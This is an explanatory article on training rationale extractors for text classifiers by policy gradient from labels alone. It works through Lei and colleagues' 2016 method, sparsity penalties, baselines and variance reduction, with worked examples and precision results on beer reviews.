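# Learning to extract short text rationales for a classifier by reinforcement learning from labels alone

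## What is an extracted rationale, and why learn it from labels alone?

Rationale extraction is a way to build text classifiers that show the evidence behind each prediction. One part of the classifier picks a few words or phrases from the input, and the other predicts the label from only those words. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for text and trained it by reinforcement learning, without telling it which words to pick. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) starts from the same two-part architecture and tries to make it work for small models.

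The 2016 paper opens with a beer review that gives five stars for look and four for smell. The review's 61 words cover a doubt about the beer's style, then its taste, color, carbonation and aroma. Only part of the review bears on the look, and for that rating Lei and colleagues want the system to return the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

That phrase is the rationale, the words of the input that the system selects to justify its prediction. The extractor network selects the rationale (many papers call this network the "generator" or "selector"), and the predictor network predicts the rating from the rationale alone (the 2016 paper calls it the "encoder"). The extractor produces a mask, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. For this review, the mask has twenty zeros, then six ones for the chosen phrase, then thirty-five zeros. The words marked with zeros form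 the complement. The selection rate is the share of the input that the rationale contains, here 6 words out of 61, or about 10%.

### When a selection counts as a rationale

Lei and colleagues set two requirements: the selected words should form short, coherent pieces of text and suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added a condition on the complement (the unselected words) and expressed all the requirements as formulas. In their notation, X is the input text, Y the label, Z the mask, R the rationale and Rᶜ the complement.

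Sufficiency means that the rationale alone predicts the label as well as the whole text does:

p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

Someone who sees only the ruby phrase would guess a high score for look, much as a reader of the full review would. They are less certain to guess five stars rather than four, and in practice researchers accept a rationale that leads to approximately the same prediction as the full text.

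Comprehensiveness means that the complement holds little information about the label:

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the label is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. The formula requires the complement to leave more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least h. The ruby phrase does not satisfy this especially well, because its complement still contains "a relatively brilliant finish", which also praises the look. A strict reading would therefore require a longer rationale.

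Compactness pulls the other way. The rationale should be short and made of few unbroken pieces:

Σ Zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

The left sum counts the selected words. The right sum counts the places where the mask switches between zero and one, so it grows with the number of separate pieces. For the ruby phrase, the sums are 6 and 2, while six non-adjacent words from the middle of the review would give 6 and 12. Without a limit of this kind, the entire review would count as a sufficient rationale.

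Training usually aims for sufficiency using the maximum mutual information criterion, which chooses the rationale that is most informative about the label and so minimizes H(Y | R). Yu and colleagues added comprehensiveness mainly to prevent degeneration, in which the extractor passes the label to the predictor through an arbitrary code in the selection instead of selecting real evidence.

None of these formulas refers to a human reader or to what happened inside the model. The literature has separate terms for those concerns. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. Suppose a classifier of job applications relies on the applicant's gender but highlights the paragraph about work experience. The highlighted text looks like a good reason for the decision,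 but it is not a faithful explanation.

An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to people or matches what they would have marked themselves. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example, which they say is hand-picked, where the extractor selected only a full stop from a beer review and the predictor still got the appearance label right. This rationale is implausible because a person wouldn't mark a full stop as evidence of how a beer looks.

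Readability is how easily a person can understand the rationale by itself. Yu and colleagues show a negative review of a cloudy, washed-out beer with no head and no lacing. The 2016 method extracted "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" from it. These words come from the right part of the text, but a reader who sees only them cannot tell what the beer lacked.

In practice, a rationale can have some of these properties while badly lacking others. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, applied two extraction techniques to an already trained classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They scored sufficiency on a scale where 0 means no better than a blank page and 1 means as good as the full text. The better technique reached 0.61, against 0.25 for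 randomly scored words, and also scored highest for comprehensiveness. A legal expert read its snippets for ten cases and judged that in seven of them the snippets neither supported the finding of a violation nor were enough to establish one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The study is small, with ten cases and one expert, but an overly strict expert is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

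### Marking the words by hand

The obvious alternative to learning from labels alone is to have people mark the phrases that support each label and train on those marks. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) did this in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of them highlighted phrases in 1,800 movie reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and they trained the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking only half of those reviews raised it to 91.7%.

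So the marked phrases help. Three of the four annotators took only about twice as long to give the label and the phrases as to give the label alone, because anyone who classifies a review has to find reasons in it anyway. The fourth took four and a half times as long. Annotation is more expensive when it requires experts. Namazov and colleagues stopped at ten cases because their expert study cost thousands of euros.

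Labels, by contrast, often exist already. Visitors to a beer website, for example, post millions of star ratings without being paid. Lei and colleagues therefore assume only the data an ordinary classifier needs, texts with labels, and train without marked rationales.

It is also unclear what a model would learn from the marks. When Zaidan and colleagues compared pairs of annotators, between 40% and 80% of one annotator's phrases overlapped with something the other had marked, depending on the pair. A classifier may also be able to use text that people don't mark. Zaidan and colleagues found that training on the marked phrases alone gave worse results than training on reviews with those phrases removed. The comparison is slightly unfair because the test reviews were complete, and the classifier trained only on phrases had never seen a complete review, but it does show that the unmarked text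 contained useful evidence.

Rationales are harder to learn without the marks. A five-star rating for look doesn't show which of the 61 words earned it, and many different selections may seem to account for it equally well. *Learn from A Rationalist* calls the final prediction a "remote" supervision signal and notes that the training is circular, because the extractor needs guidance from the predictor to find the important words, while the predictor can learn only from the words the extractor selects.

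### Why not read the importance off an ordinary classifier

By 2016, many neural networks already computed weights that looked like measures of each word's importance. An attention mechanism assigns a weight to each position in the text and passes on the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Since the network computes these weights anyway, making a heat map of the review only requires shading each word by its weight.

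The problem is that the weights usually apply to contextual vectors rather than to the words themselves. Each vector is a list of numbers that the network computes from a word and the text on both sides of it. As Jain and colleagues point out, the vector at one position may hold information from any or all of the other words. A heavy weight on "color" may therefore reflect "pleasant", or "delicious" from the sentence before. They conclude that a heat map over the original words is misleading as an explanation.

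Importance scores computed after the fact have a different weakness, in that they may not reflect the classifier's actual reasons. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple proxy model to the classifier's behavior around a single input and takes the important words from the proxy, which is only an approximation. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the classifiers, which were not designed to be explainable.

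Rationale extraction avoids both problems by cutting the text before the predictor receives it. Lei and colleagues describe their method as a kind of stochastic attention, except that selection is a separate step whose output they can control directly. A word with a zero in the mask contributes nothing to the predictor's input. But the extractor still reads the whole review, so researchers disagree about how far this cut guarantees faithfulness.

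### The beer reviews

The field usually tests its methods on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) collected 1,586,259 of these reviews, each with free text and separate ratings for feel, look, smell, taste and overall impression. Papers on rationales mostly call the first three palate, appearance and aroma. The reviews average about 145 words.

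McAuley and colleagues also wanted to know which sentence discusses which aspect. They had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label the 9,245 sentences of 1,000 reviews. These labels matched the researchers' own only about 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So they hired two people who could answer questions about beer, who labeled the same reviews in about 40 hours with a kappa of 0.93. At that pace, labeling the whole corpus would take more than 60,000 hours.

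This gives researchers many ratings to train on and a small annotated set for testing. Lei and colleagues scaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, trained on them alone, and kept the annotated reviews (994 by their count) for checking the rationales. Liu and colleagues were still running experiments on the aroma ratings in 2025.

Two properties of the data affect every result on them. The annotations label whole sentences by topic, so a selected word can count as correct without expressing praise or criticism. The ratings are also correlated, by 63.5% on average and by as much as 79.1% for taste and overall impression, so a model could predict the look rating quite well from compliments about the taste. To reduce these correlations, Lei and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts each aspect's rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. That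 left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste, which still had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall rating.

Yu and colleagues turned the appearance ratings into a yes-or-no task by splitting them at 0.6, and most later work uses labels of this kind. They considered the task relatively easy because reviews often cover each aspect in a single sentence with a clear verdict. The version in *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) has 16,891 training reviews per class for appearance. Human annotators marked 18.5% of the words in its annotated appearance reviews and 15.6% in those for aroma. Only 13 of the 936 annotated appearance reviews belong to the smaller class, so a score on this set almost entirely reflects performance on the larger one.

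### Loss, gradient and sampled choice

A classifier here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns the words of a text into vectors, combines them, and outputs a probability for each label or, in the 2016 beer experiments, a predicted rating. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Lei and colleagues use the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings, so predicting 0.8 when the true rating is 1.0 gives a loss of 0.04. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 0.69 if it was 50%.

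The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a slight change in each parameter. Each training step uses it to move all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well as long as small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the loss.

A mask breaks that condition. An extractor might score each word and select those that score above 0.5. If the score of "ruby" rises from 0.62 to 0.63, the mask doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either, and the gradient is zero. At exactly 0.5, the gradient does not exist because the word's selection changes abruptly. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys ways around this obstacle, which arises wherever a network makes a discrete choice in the middle of its computation.

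One of them is to choose the mask at random. The extractor outputs a probability of keeping each word, and the training program uses these probabilities to decide at random, separately for each word, whether to keep it. Each word is still either kept or dropped, but the average loss over all possible draws changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient that training can follow. Computing that average exactly is infeasible because a 61-word review has 2⁶¹ possible masks, more than two billion billion. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks per review and learn from those by policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE, which makes choices that led to a higher reward than usual more probable.

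## How does reinforcement learning train the extractor?

Lei and colleagues train both networks on the same loss, computed for each selection, which adds the predictor's error to a penalty for long or scattered rationales. The predictor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The extractor's selection is sampled at random, and gradients can't pass back through that sampling step to its parameters, so the extractor learns by policy gradient instead.

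### The predictor and the extractor

The predictor is a recurrent network. It reads the rationale one word at a time, updates a list of numbers called the hidden state after each word, and computes the rating from the final state:

hᵢ = f(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

ŷ = σ(W hₙ + b)

Here xᵢ is the vector for the i-th word, hₙ is the state after the last one, and W and b are parameters. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which is also the range of the scaled ratings. The loss is the squared error:

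L(z, x, y) = ‖ŷ − y‖²

The prediction loss depends on the mask z because the predictor receives only the words that z selects. If the model predicts several aspects at once, the loss is the sum of their squared errors.

The extractor reads the whole review with two recurrent networks, one running forward and one backward, so its representation of each word reflects the text on both sides. From this representation it computes a score aᵢ for each word, called the logit, and converts it into the probability of selecting that word, pᵢ = σ(aᵢ), where σ is the sigmoid function. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88.

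In the simpler of two versions, the program decides on each word separately. The probability of a whole mask is then a product with one factor per word:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x) · … · p(zₙ | x)

The probability of a mask is the product of one factor per word, which is pᵢ if the mask selects the word and 1 − pᵢ if it doesn't. Lei and colleagues found this independent selection often sufficient, but it can't make the selection of one word depend on which others are drawn. Suppose a four-word text consists of two two-word phrases, either of which would justify the rating alone, so the good masks are 1100 and 0011. An independent extractor can learn to always produce one of these masks. If it instead gives every word a probability of 0.5 so that both remain possible, it draws a good mask only one time in eight, and otherwise selects fragments, the whole text or nothing.

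The sequential version makes each decision depend on the earlier ones:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Another small recurrent network keeps track of what the extractor has selected so far. This lets the extractor continue a phrase it has started, or skip a word that repeats one it already has. However, the program then has to draw the mask one word at a time.

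All these networks are small. The predictor has two layers of 200 units, the extractor uses 200 units in each direction, and the sequential version adds a layer of 30. The two versions of the extractor have 323,000 and 358,000 parameters. For the recurrent step f, Lei and colleagues use their own design, which keeps running averages of features of word pairs, including pairs that aren't adjacent, such as "no" and "head" in "no visible head". When they tested predictors on full reviews, this design had a slightly lower error than the more common LSTM (0.0087 against 0.0094) with half the parameters.

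### The penalty and the expected cost

The penalty charges for the two quantities that define compactness, the number of selected words and the number of switches between selected and unselected:

Ω(z) = λ₁ Σ zᵢ + λ₂ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The cost of a mask is the sum of loss and penalty:

cost(z, x, y) = L(z, x, y) + Ω(z)

For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.0002, 0.0003 or 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. A separate phrase in the middle of a review causes two switches, which add 4λ₁ to the penalty, as much as four extra words. If two selected phrases are fewer than four words apart, selecting the gap as well therefore lowers the total loss, as long as this doesn't change the prediction. The ruby phrase, with six words and two switches, has a penalty of 10λ₁, or 0.002 to 0.004. Six scattered words from the same review would have a penalty of 30λ₁.

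These amounts are small compared with the loss from a bad prediction. If the true rating is 1.0, improving the prediction from 0.8 to 0.85 lowers the loss by 0.0175, which offsets the penalty for more than 40 additional words even at the highest λ₁. The penalty therefore mainly removes words that hardly affect the prediction. Its weights also have to suit the scale of the loss. To find similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum, the same researchers used the method with a different loss and values of λ₁ between 0.008 and 0.015.

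The weights don't set the selection rate directly, so researchers have to try several values and see how much text the trained extractor selects. The penalty also grows with the number of words selected, so selecting 10% of a 300-word review incurs twice the penalty of selecting 10% of a 150-word review. In later work, Jain and colleagues divide the number of selected words by the length of the text and penalize only the share above a chosen limit, and *Breaking Free from MMI* describes a penalty that pulls the selection rate toward a target.

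Since nobody provides the right mask, training minimizes the expected cost, which is the average over all masks the extractor might draw, weighted by their probabilities:

minimize Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E[cost(z, x, y)], with z drawn from p(z | x)

The outer sum runs over the training reviews and their ratings, and the minimization covers the parameters of both networks.

The 2016 objective averages the losses from different masks, not the predictions. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) restates this objective in terms of probabilities and shows that it is a bound on a more lenient one, which averages the predictions first. Suppose an extractor draws two masks equally often, and the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 90% with one and 10% with the other. Averaging the predictions gives 50%, a cross-entropy loss of 0.69,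 while averaging the losses gives 1.20. Under the stricter 2016 objective, a good mask therefore does not make up for a bad one. This is appropriate because a reader normally sees only one rationale per prediction.

### Selecting words as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning deals with an agent that observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the expected reward goes up. Rationale extraction fits this description with the following assignments:

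- The state is the input text.
- The action is the whole mask.
- The policy is the extractor's distribution p(z | x).
- The reward is the negative cost.

Every episode lasts one step, because the choice of mask doesn't affect which review comes next. This makes the problem much simpler than chess, where an early move affects all later positions. It is still harder than ordinary supervised learning, because the extractor receives a reward only for the mask it tried. A reward of −0.05 for the ruby phrase doesn't show whether another phrase would have done better, or which of the six words was useful.

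Lei and colleagues write about costs rather than rewards and mention only toward the end that their training is "REINFORCE-style". *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) makes the connection to reinforcement learning explicit. It treats their sequential selector as a policy and trains it, using a reward based on question-answer pairs, to pick the words of a summary. The system uses the reward only during training, so it can later summarize documents that come without questions. A trained extractor can likewise select a rationale from a review that has no rating.

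If the extractor selects words sequentially, one could also treat each word as a separate step, with a reward only after the last one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes language model training this way, with each generated token as an action and a reward only at the end of the response. Both views give the same gradient here, because the log-probability of a mask is the sum of the log-probabilities of its individual decisions.

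### Why backpropagation stops at the mask

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, multiplies rates of change along the path from the cost back to each parameter. For the logit of one word, that product would be:

∂cost/∂aᵢ = ∂cost/∂zᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂pᵢ · ∂pᵢ/∂aᵢ

The middle factor is zero for practically every draw. To draw zᵢ, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and selects the word if u is below pᵢ. Once drawn, u acts as a hard cutoff, just as a fixed 0.5 would, so a slight change in pᵢ almost never changes the mask. The product is therefore almost always zero too, and the extractor would learn nothing about which words to select.

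The expected cost does respond to pᵢ. For a text of a single word, it is

E[cost] = p · cost(1) + (1 − p) · cost(0)

and its derivative with respect to p is cost(1) − cost(0), the difference that selecting the word makes. For a longer text, policy gradient estimates the same kind of derivative from a few sampled masks.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Let θ stand for the extractor's parameters. The expected cost for one review is a sum over masks:

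E[cost] = Σ p(z | x) · cost(z)

The extractor's parameters affect only the probabilities. Once a mask is fixed, its loss depends on the predictor, and its penalty depends on nothing but the mask itself. The gradient therefore applies to the probabilities alone:

∇E[cost] = Σ cost(z) · ∇p(z | x)

This is still a sum over all masks, and because the terms are no longer weighted by probabilities, it isn't an average that sampling could estimate. A standard identity restores the weights. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p · ∇log p. Substituting this gives

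∇E[cost] = Σ p(z | x) · cost(z) · ∇log p(z | x) = E[cost(z) · ∇log p(z | x)]

Now the gradient is an average over masks drawn from the extractor. The program can draw K masks and take the mean:

∇E[cost] ≈ (1/K) Σ cost(z⁽ᵏ⁾) · ∇log p(z⁽ᵏ⁾ | x)

This formula does not require the derivative of the cost with respect to the mask. Wu describes the loss in this method as a black box because training the extractor requires only the loss's value.

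For a single word, the factor ∇log p has a simple form. The log-probability of the decision is log pᵢ if the program selects the word and log(1 − pᵢ) if it doesn't. With pᵢ = σ(aᵢ), the derivatives with respect to the logit are 1 − pᵢ and −pᵢ. One expression covers both cases:

∂log p(z | x)/∂aᵢ = zᵢ − pᵢ

The estimated gradient for a word's logit is thus the average of cost × (zᵢ − pᵢ). The factor zᵢ − pᵢ is positive when the program selected the word and negative when it didn't, and its magnitude is larger when the decision was less probable. In the one-word text, the expected value of this estimate is p(1 − p)(cost(1) − cost(0)), which is the exact derivative from above multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid.

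Ordinary backpropagation then turns these gradients at the logits into gradients for all the extractor's parameters. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a negative gradient at a word's logit raises the probability of selecting that word. All reviews share these parameters, so if "ruby" is useful in one review, the extractor becomes more likely to select it in others.

### The predictor gets an ordinary gradient

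The predictor's parameters, φ, have no influence on the probability of a mask or on the penalty. Their gradient therefore moves inside the average without any extra factor:

∇E[cost] = E[∇L(z, x, y)]

For each sampled mask, the program runs the predictor on the few selected words, compares the prediction with the true rating and backpropagates the squared error, as it would for any other text. Lei and colleagues call the overall procedure a "doubly stochastic gradient" because it randomly samples both the reviews for each training step and the extractor's masks for those reviews.

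The same mask gives the predictor much more information to train on than the extractor. The predictor's gradient shows the direction of the rating error and how each parameter contributed to it, while the extractor receives only one number for the entire mask. As the predictor learns, the number for any given mask changes, so the extractor's objective keeps shifting, which is one source of instability in joint training.

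### The training loop

Put together, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of reviews with their ratings.
2. Run the extractor on each review to get a selection probability for every word.
3. Draw a few masks per review from these probabilities.
4. Run the predictor on the words that each mask selects, and compute the squared error.
5. Add the penalty, λ₁ times the number of selected words plus λ₂ times the number of switches, with λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ = 2λ₁. The result is the cost of the mask.
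6. Update the predictor by backpropagating the squared error, averaged over the masks.
7. Update the extractor. Multiply each mask's cost by zᵢ − pᵢ for every word, average over the masks, and backpropagate from the logits.
8. Discard the masks and continue with the next batch.

Lei and colleagues set aside 10,000 reviews to decide when to stop training, and kept the version of the model with the lowest cost on them. They did not use the sentence annotations to make this choice. Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation, which selected rationales about as accurately as the original, used batches of 256 reviews, a learning rate of 0.0004 with the Adam optimizer (a common variant of gradient descent) and 100 passes over the data.

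Step 8 discards the masks because the derivation requires masks drawn with the current probabilities, and each update changes those probabilities slightly. Old masks can be reused if each one is weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Han and Hu show how language model training relies on such weights, and warn that for long sequences the ratios can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the average. Drawing a new mask for a beer review takes little compute, so there is little reason to take this risk.

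### A worked example with four words

Suppose the text is "beautiful color nice aroma" and its true rating for look is 1.0. The extractor has just started training and selects each word with a probability of 0.5. Because the text is so short, this example uses larger penalties, λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.04. The program draws three masks, which select "beautiful color", "beautiful nice" and "aroma". The predictor outputs 0.8 for each of the first two and 0.4 for the third.

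| Mask | Selected words | Loss | Penalty for words | Penalty for switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | beautiful color | 0.04 | 2 × 0.02 | 1 × 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1010 | beautiful nice | 0.04 | 2 × 0.02 | 3 × 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0001 | aroma | 0.36 | 1 × 0.02 | 1 × 0.04 | 0.42 |

The table counts only switches between neighboring words, so a selection that touches the start or end of the text causes no switch there.

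Since every probability is 0.5, the factor zᵢ − pᵢ is +0.5 for a selected word and −0.5 for an unselected one. For "beautiful", which appears in the first two masks, the estimated gradient is

(0.12 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.42 × 0.5) / 3 = −0.017

The next table shows the result for all four words, first with the original costs and then with the mean cost, 0.247, subtracted from each.

| Word | Gradient from raw costs | Gradient with the mean cost subtracted |
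|---|---|---|
| beautiful | −0.017 | −0.058 |
| color | −0.083 | −0.042 |
| nice | −0.057 | −0.016 |
| aroma | +0.017 | +0.058 |

Training moves against the gradient, so using the raw costs would raise the probability of "color" the most, "nice" less, and "beautiful" only slightly. These updates fit the evidence poorly, because "beautiful" was in both low-cost masks and absent from the high-cost one, while "nice" was missing from the lowest-cost mask.

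The raw numbers go wrong because every cost is positive, so each mask, even a good one, lowers the probability of the words it selected and raises the probability of the words it left out. This affects "beautiful" most because the program happened to select it twice and each of the other words once. The masks 1100 and 1010 both lower its probability, and only the larger upward push from the bad mask outweighs them.

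Subtracting the mean cost gives the three masks values of −0.127, −0.047 and +0.173, where a negative value means the mask is better than average. All three masks now push toward selecting "beautiful", which was in both good masks but not the bad one, and against selecting "aroma", which was only in the bad one. "Color" comes second because it was in the better of the two good masks. "Nice" gets a small push upward, mostly because it was absent from the bad mask. The resulting order is beautiful, color, nice, aroma, which is how a person would rank the words for a rating of the beer's look.

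The subtraction removes the difference between the two columns, which is the mean cost times the average of zᵢ − 0.5. This term is +0.041 for "beautiful" and −0.041 for the other three words. It reflects only how often the program happened to select each word. Over many draws, zᵢ averages 0.5 and the term vanishes, but with three masks it is large enough to reverse the order.

A larger constant would distort the raw gradients more. Suppose the cost of every mask rose by 1.0, perhaps because the review is hard to rate from any selection. The masks would still rank the same, but the raw gradients would become +0.150 for "beautiful", −0.250 for "color", −0.223 for "nice" and −0.150 for "aroma". The extractor would become less likely to select its best word and more likely to select its worst. The gradients with the mean subtracted would not change.

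### What a baseline does to the variance

A number that one subtracts from the costs in this way is called a baseline. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that it doesn't depend on the mask it applies to. The reason is that the probabilities of all masks add up to 1, whatever the parameters are:

E[b · ∇log p(z | x)] = b · Σ p · (∇p / p) = b · ∇Σ p = b · ∇1 = 0

So a baseline adds nothing on average, and it can still reduce the variance, which measures how much the estimate fluctuates from one draw to the next. For the four-word text, the effect is easy to calculate. A single mask gives the estimate (cost − b)(zᵢ − 0.5), and the square of zᵢ − 0.5 is always 0.25. If gᵢ is the true gradient, the variance is

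0.25 · E[(cost − b)²] − gᵢ²

Only the first term contains b, and it is smallest when b equals the expected cost. If the three sampled costs are typical, this term is 0.0192 without a baseline and 0.0040 with a baseline of 0.247. The variance then falls by at least the same factor, almost five, so without the baseline the program would need at least about five times as many masks for an equally steady estimate.

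When the probabilities differ from 0.5, the best constant baseline is an average of the costs that gives more weight to masks containing improbable decisions. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a variance-minimizing baseline of this kind and treats the mean reward of the other samples as a simple approximation to it.

Lei and colleagues derived their gradient without a baseline and mentioned variance reduction only as an optional way to make training more stable. The worked example suggests that leaving out the baseline hurts training when the program draws only a few masks, but their extractor still learned to pick the right sentences with high precision. Training on tens of thousands of reviews per aspect helped, because chance errors from individual reviews tend to cancel out when all the reviews update the same parameters.

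### The sample's own cost in the mean

The mean of 0.247 in the example is not quite a proper baseline, because it includes the cost it is subtracted from and so depends on the mask being evaluated. Each mask pulls the mean toward its own cost, which makes the difference between them smaller. On average, the gradient estimate keeps its direction but is scaled by a factor that Han and Hu give as (G − 1)/G for G samples. With three masks, the gradients are on average two thirds of what they should be. With two masks they are half, and with one mask they are always zero, since its cost is the mean.

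The leave-one-out mean avoids this. For each mask, it averages only the costs of the others:

bₖ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ cost(z⁽ʲ⁾), summed over all j other than k

The mask 1100, for example, has a baseline of (0.20 + 0.42)/2 = 0.31, so its value is −0.19 instead of −0.127. Because the program draws the masks independently, this baseline carries no information about the mask itself, and the estimate is correct on average. The four gradients become −0.087, −0.063, −0.023 and +0.087, exactly 1.5 times the earlier ones. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that they are easier to compute by subtracting the ordinary mean from every cost and dividing the sum by G − 1 instead of G.

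Dimitriev and Zhou (2021), in *ARMS*, study the same mathematical setting, a string of independent yes-or-no choices with one logit each, and show that the leave-one-out estimate is an average over pairs of samples. For two masks z and z′ it equals

½ · (cost(z) − cost(z′)) · (z − z′)

Words on which the two masks agree cancel out. In the example, 1100 and 1010 agree on "beautiful" and "aroma". They have the same loss, but their costs differ by 0.08 because 1100 selects a single phrase and 1010 does not. This pair therefore raises the probability of selecting "color" and lowers that of "nice" by the same amount, so the penalty for switches teaches the extractor to prefer phrases. The two pairs that include 0001 provide the evidence about which words predict the rating.

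Han and Hu call the two means practically equivalent, since they differ by a constant factor that has the same effect as a different learning rate. In rationale extraction, however, this factor scales the extractor's gradient but not the predictor's. With plain gradient descent and a shared learning rate, the ordinary mean therefore makes the extractor learn more slowly relative to the predictor. With two masks per review, the extractor would learn at half the intended speed.

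### Other ways to reduce the noise

A leave-one-out mean requires at least two masks per review, and each additional mask requires another run of the predictor. A moving average of losses from earlier training steps can serve as the baseline with only one mask per review. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applies REINFORCE to training language models on human feedback, compared the two and found leave-one-out much more effective because it computes a new baseline for each input at every step. A moving average does not distinguish an easy review, where almost any selection gives a good prediction, from a difficult one, where every selection gives a high loss.

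Another option is to average the rewards over the rest of the batch. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* reports that this can lower the variance substantially if rewards have a similar size across inputs. Beer reviews only partly meet this condition. Ratings between 0 and 1 keep the losses in the same range, but the penalty grows with the number of selected words, and long reviews have more words to select.

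Dimitriev and Zhou draw masks that tend to differ from each other, and correct the estimate for the dependence. When each word has a 0.5 probability of being selected, the best partner for a mask is its exact opposite, so 1100 would go with 0011. The two masks differ on every word, so the predictor's two runs never test the same choice for any word. This method gave better results than independent samples on generative models, but they did not test it on rationale extraction.

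None of these techniques solves credit assignment within a mask. In a review of 145 words, a single cost is the feedback for 145 decisions. A word that has no effect on the prediction should get zero gradient from the prediction loss, but each sampled mask still pushes its probability up or down, depending on which other words were selected. A baseline makes these pushes smaller but doesn't remove them. Jain and colleagues expect high variance because there are so many possible rationales that sampling explores them poorly. Lei and colleagues had seen the same difficulty and suggested restricting which masks the extractor may produce. In their experiments, both versions of the extractor selected poor rationales for the first few passes over the data and then improved, and the sequential version generally learned faster.

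## Do the snippets point to the right evidence?

The snippets mostly pointed to the right evidence in the 2016 experiments. When Lei and colleagues trained an extractor on the ratings for look, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about look. However, they had chosen training reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual. Later experiments on reviews with strongly correlated ratings gave much worse rationales.

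### Precision on the beer reviews

Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three aspects and compared its rationales with the sentence annotations. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in sentences about the target aspect.

They also tested two baselines that select about as many words. The first is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier with one weight for each word and word pair. It selects the highest-weighted ones in a review. The second is a network with attention, which selects the words with the largest attention weights.

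| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Extractor, independent selection | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Extractor, sequential selection | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selection rate was 13% for look (14% with the sequential extractor) and 7% each for smell and palate. In an average review, that is about 20 words for look and 10 each for smell and palate.

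Selecting words at random would give a precision of roughly 18.5% for look and 15.6% for smell, the shares of marked words in a later version of the annotated set. The SVM is hardly better than chance for smell. This is unsurprising, since it gives "nice" the same weight whether the word describes the color or the aroma.

The extractor was more precise than attention by about 7 points for smell and 15 to 16 for look and palate. The sequential extractor was only 0.9 to 1.5 points more precise than the independent one.

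Lei and colleagues also tested whether the rationales alone are enough to predict the ratings. They trained the sequential version on 220,000 reviews to predict all the aspects at once, and varied the penalty to change the share of words it selected. With only a few words selected, its squared error was close to that of the best predictor given full reviews. The models in the table were trained separately, so this test doesn't show that a model with 96.3% precision for look also predicts the look rating as well as a predictor given the full review.

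### What the precision leaves out

The annotations give only the topic of each sentence. One of the reviews in the 2016 paper contains the phrase "poured into an imperial pint glass with a generous head". If the annotation labels this sentence as being about the beer's look, "an imperial pint glass" and "a generous head" both count as correct, although only the head is relevant to how good the beer looked.

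Yu and colleagues point out that an extractor can get a high score by recognizing topics. Words like "color" or "head" identify the sentence about a beer's look, and that sentence usually contains enough information to predict the rating.

To make the task harder, Yu and colleagues cut the reviews down to the sentences about appearance, so that recognizing the topic no longer helps. They limited rationales to about eight words in four pieces. The 2016 method predicted the yes-or-no label with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% from the whole text and 74.3% from randomly selected words. It recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost by selecting words at random, a more modest result than its 96.3% precision.

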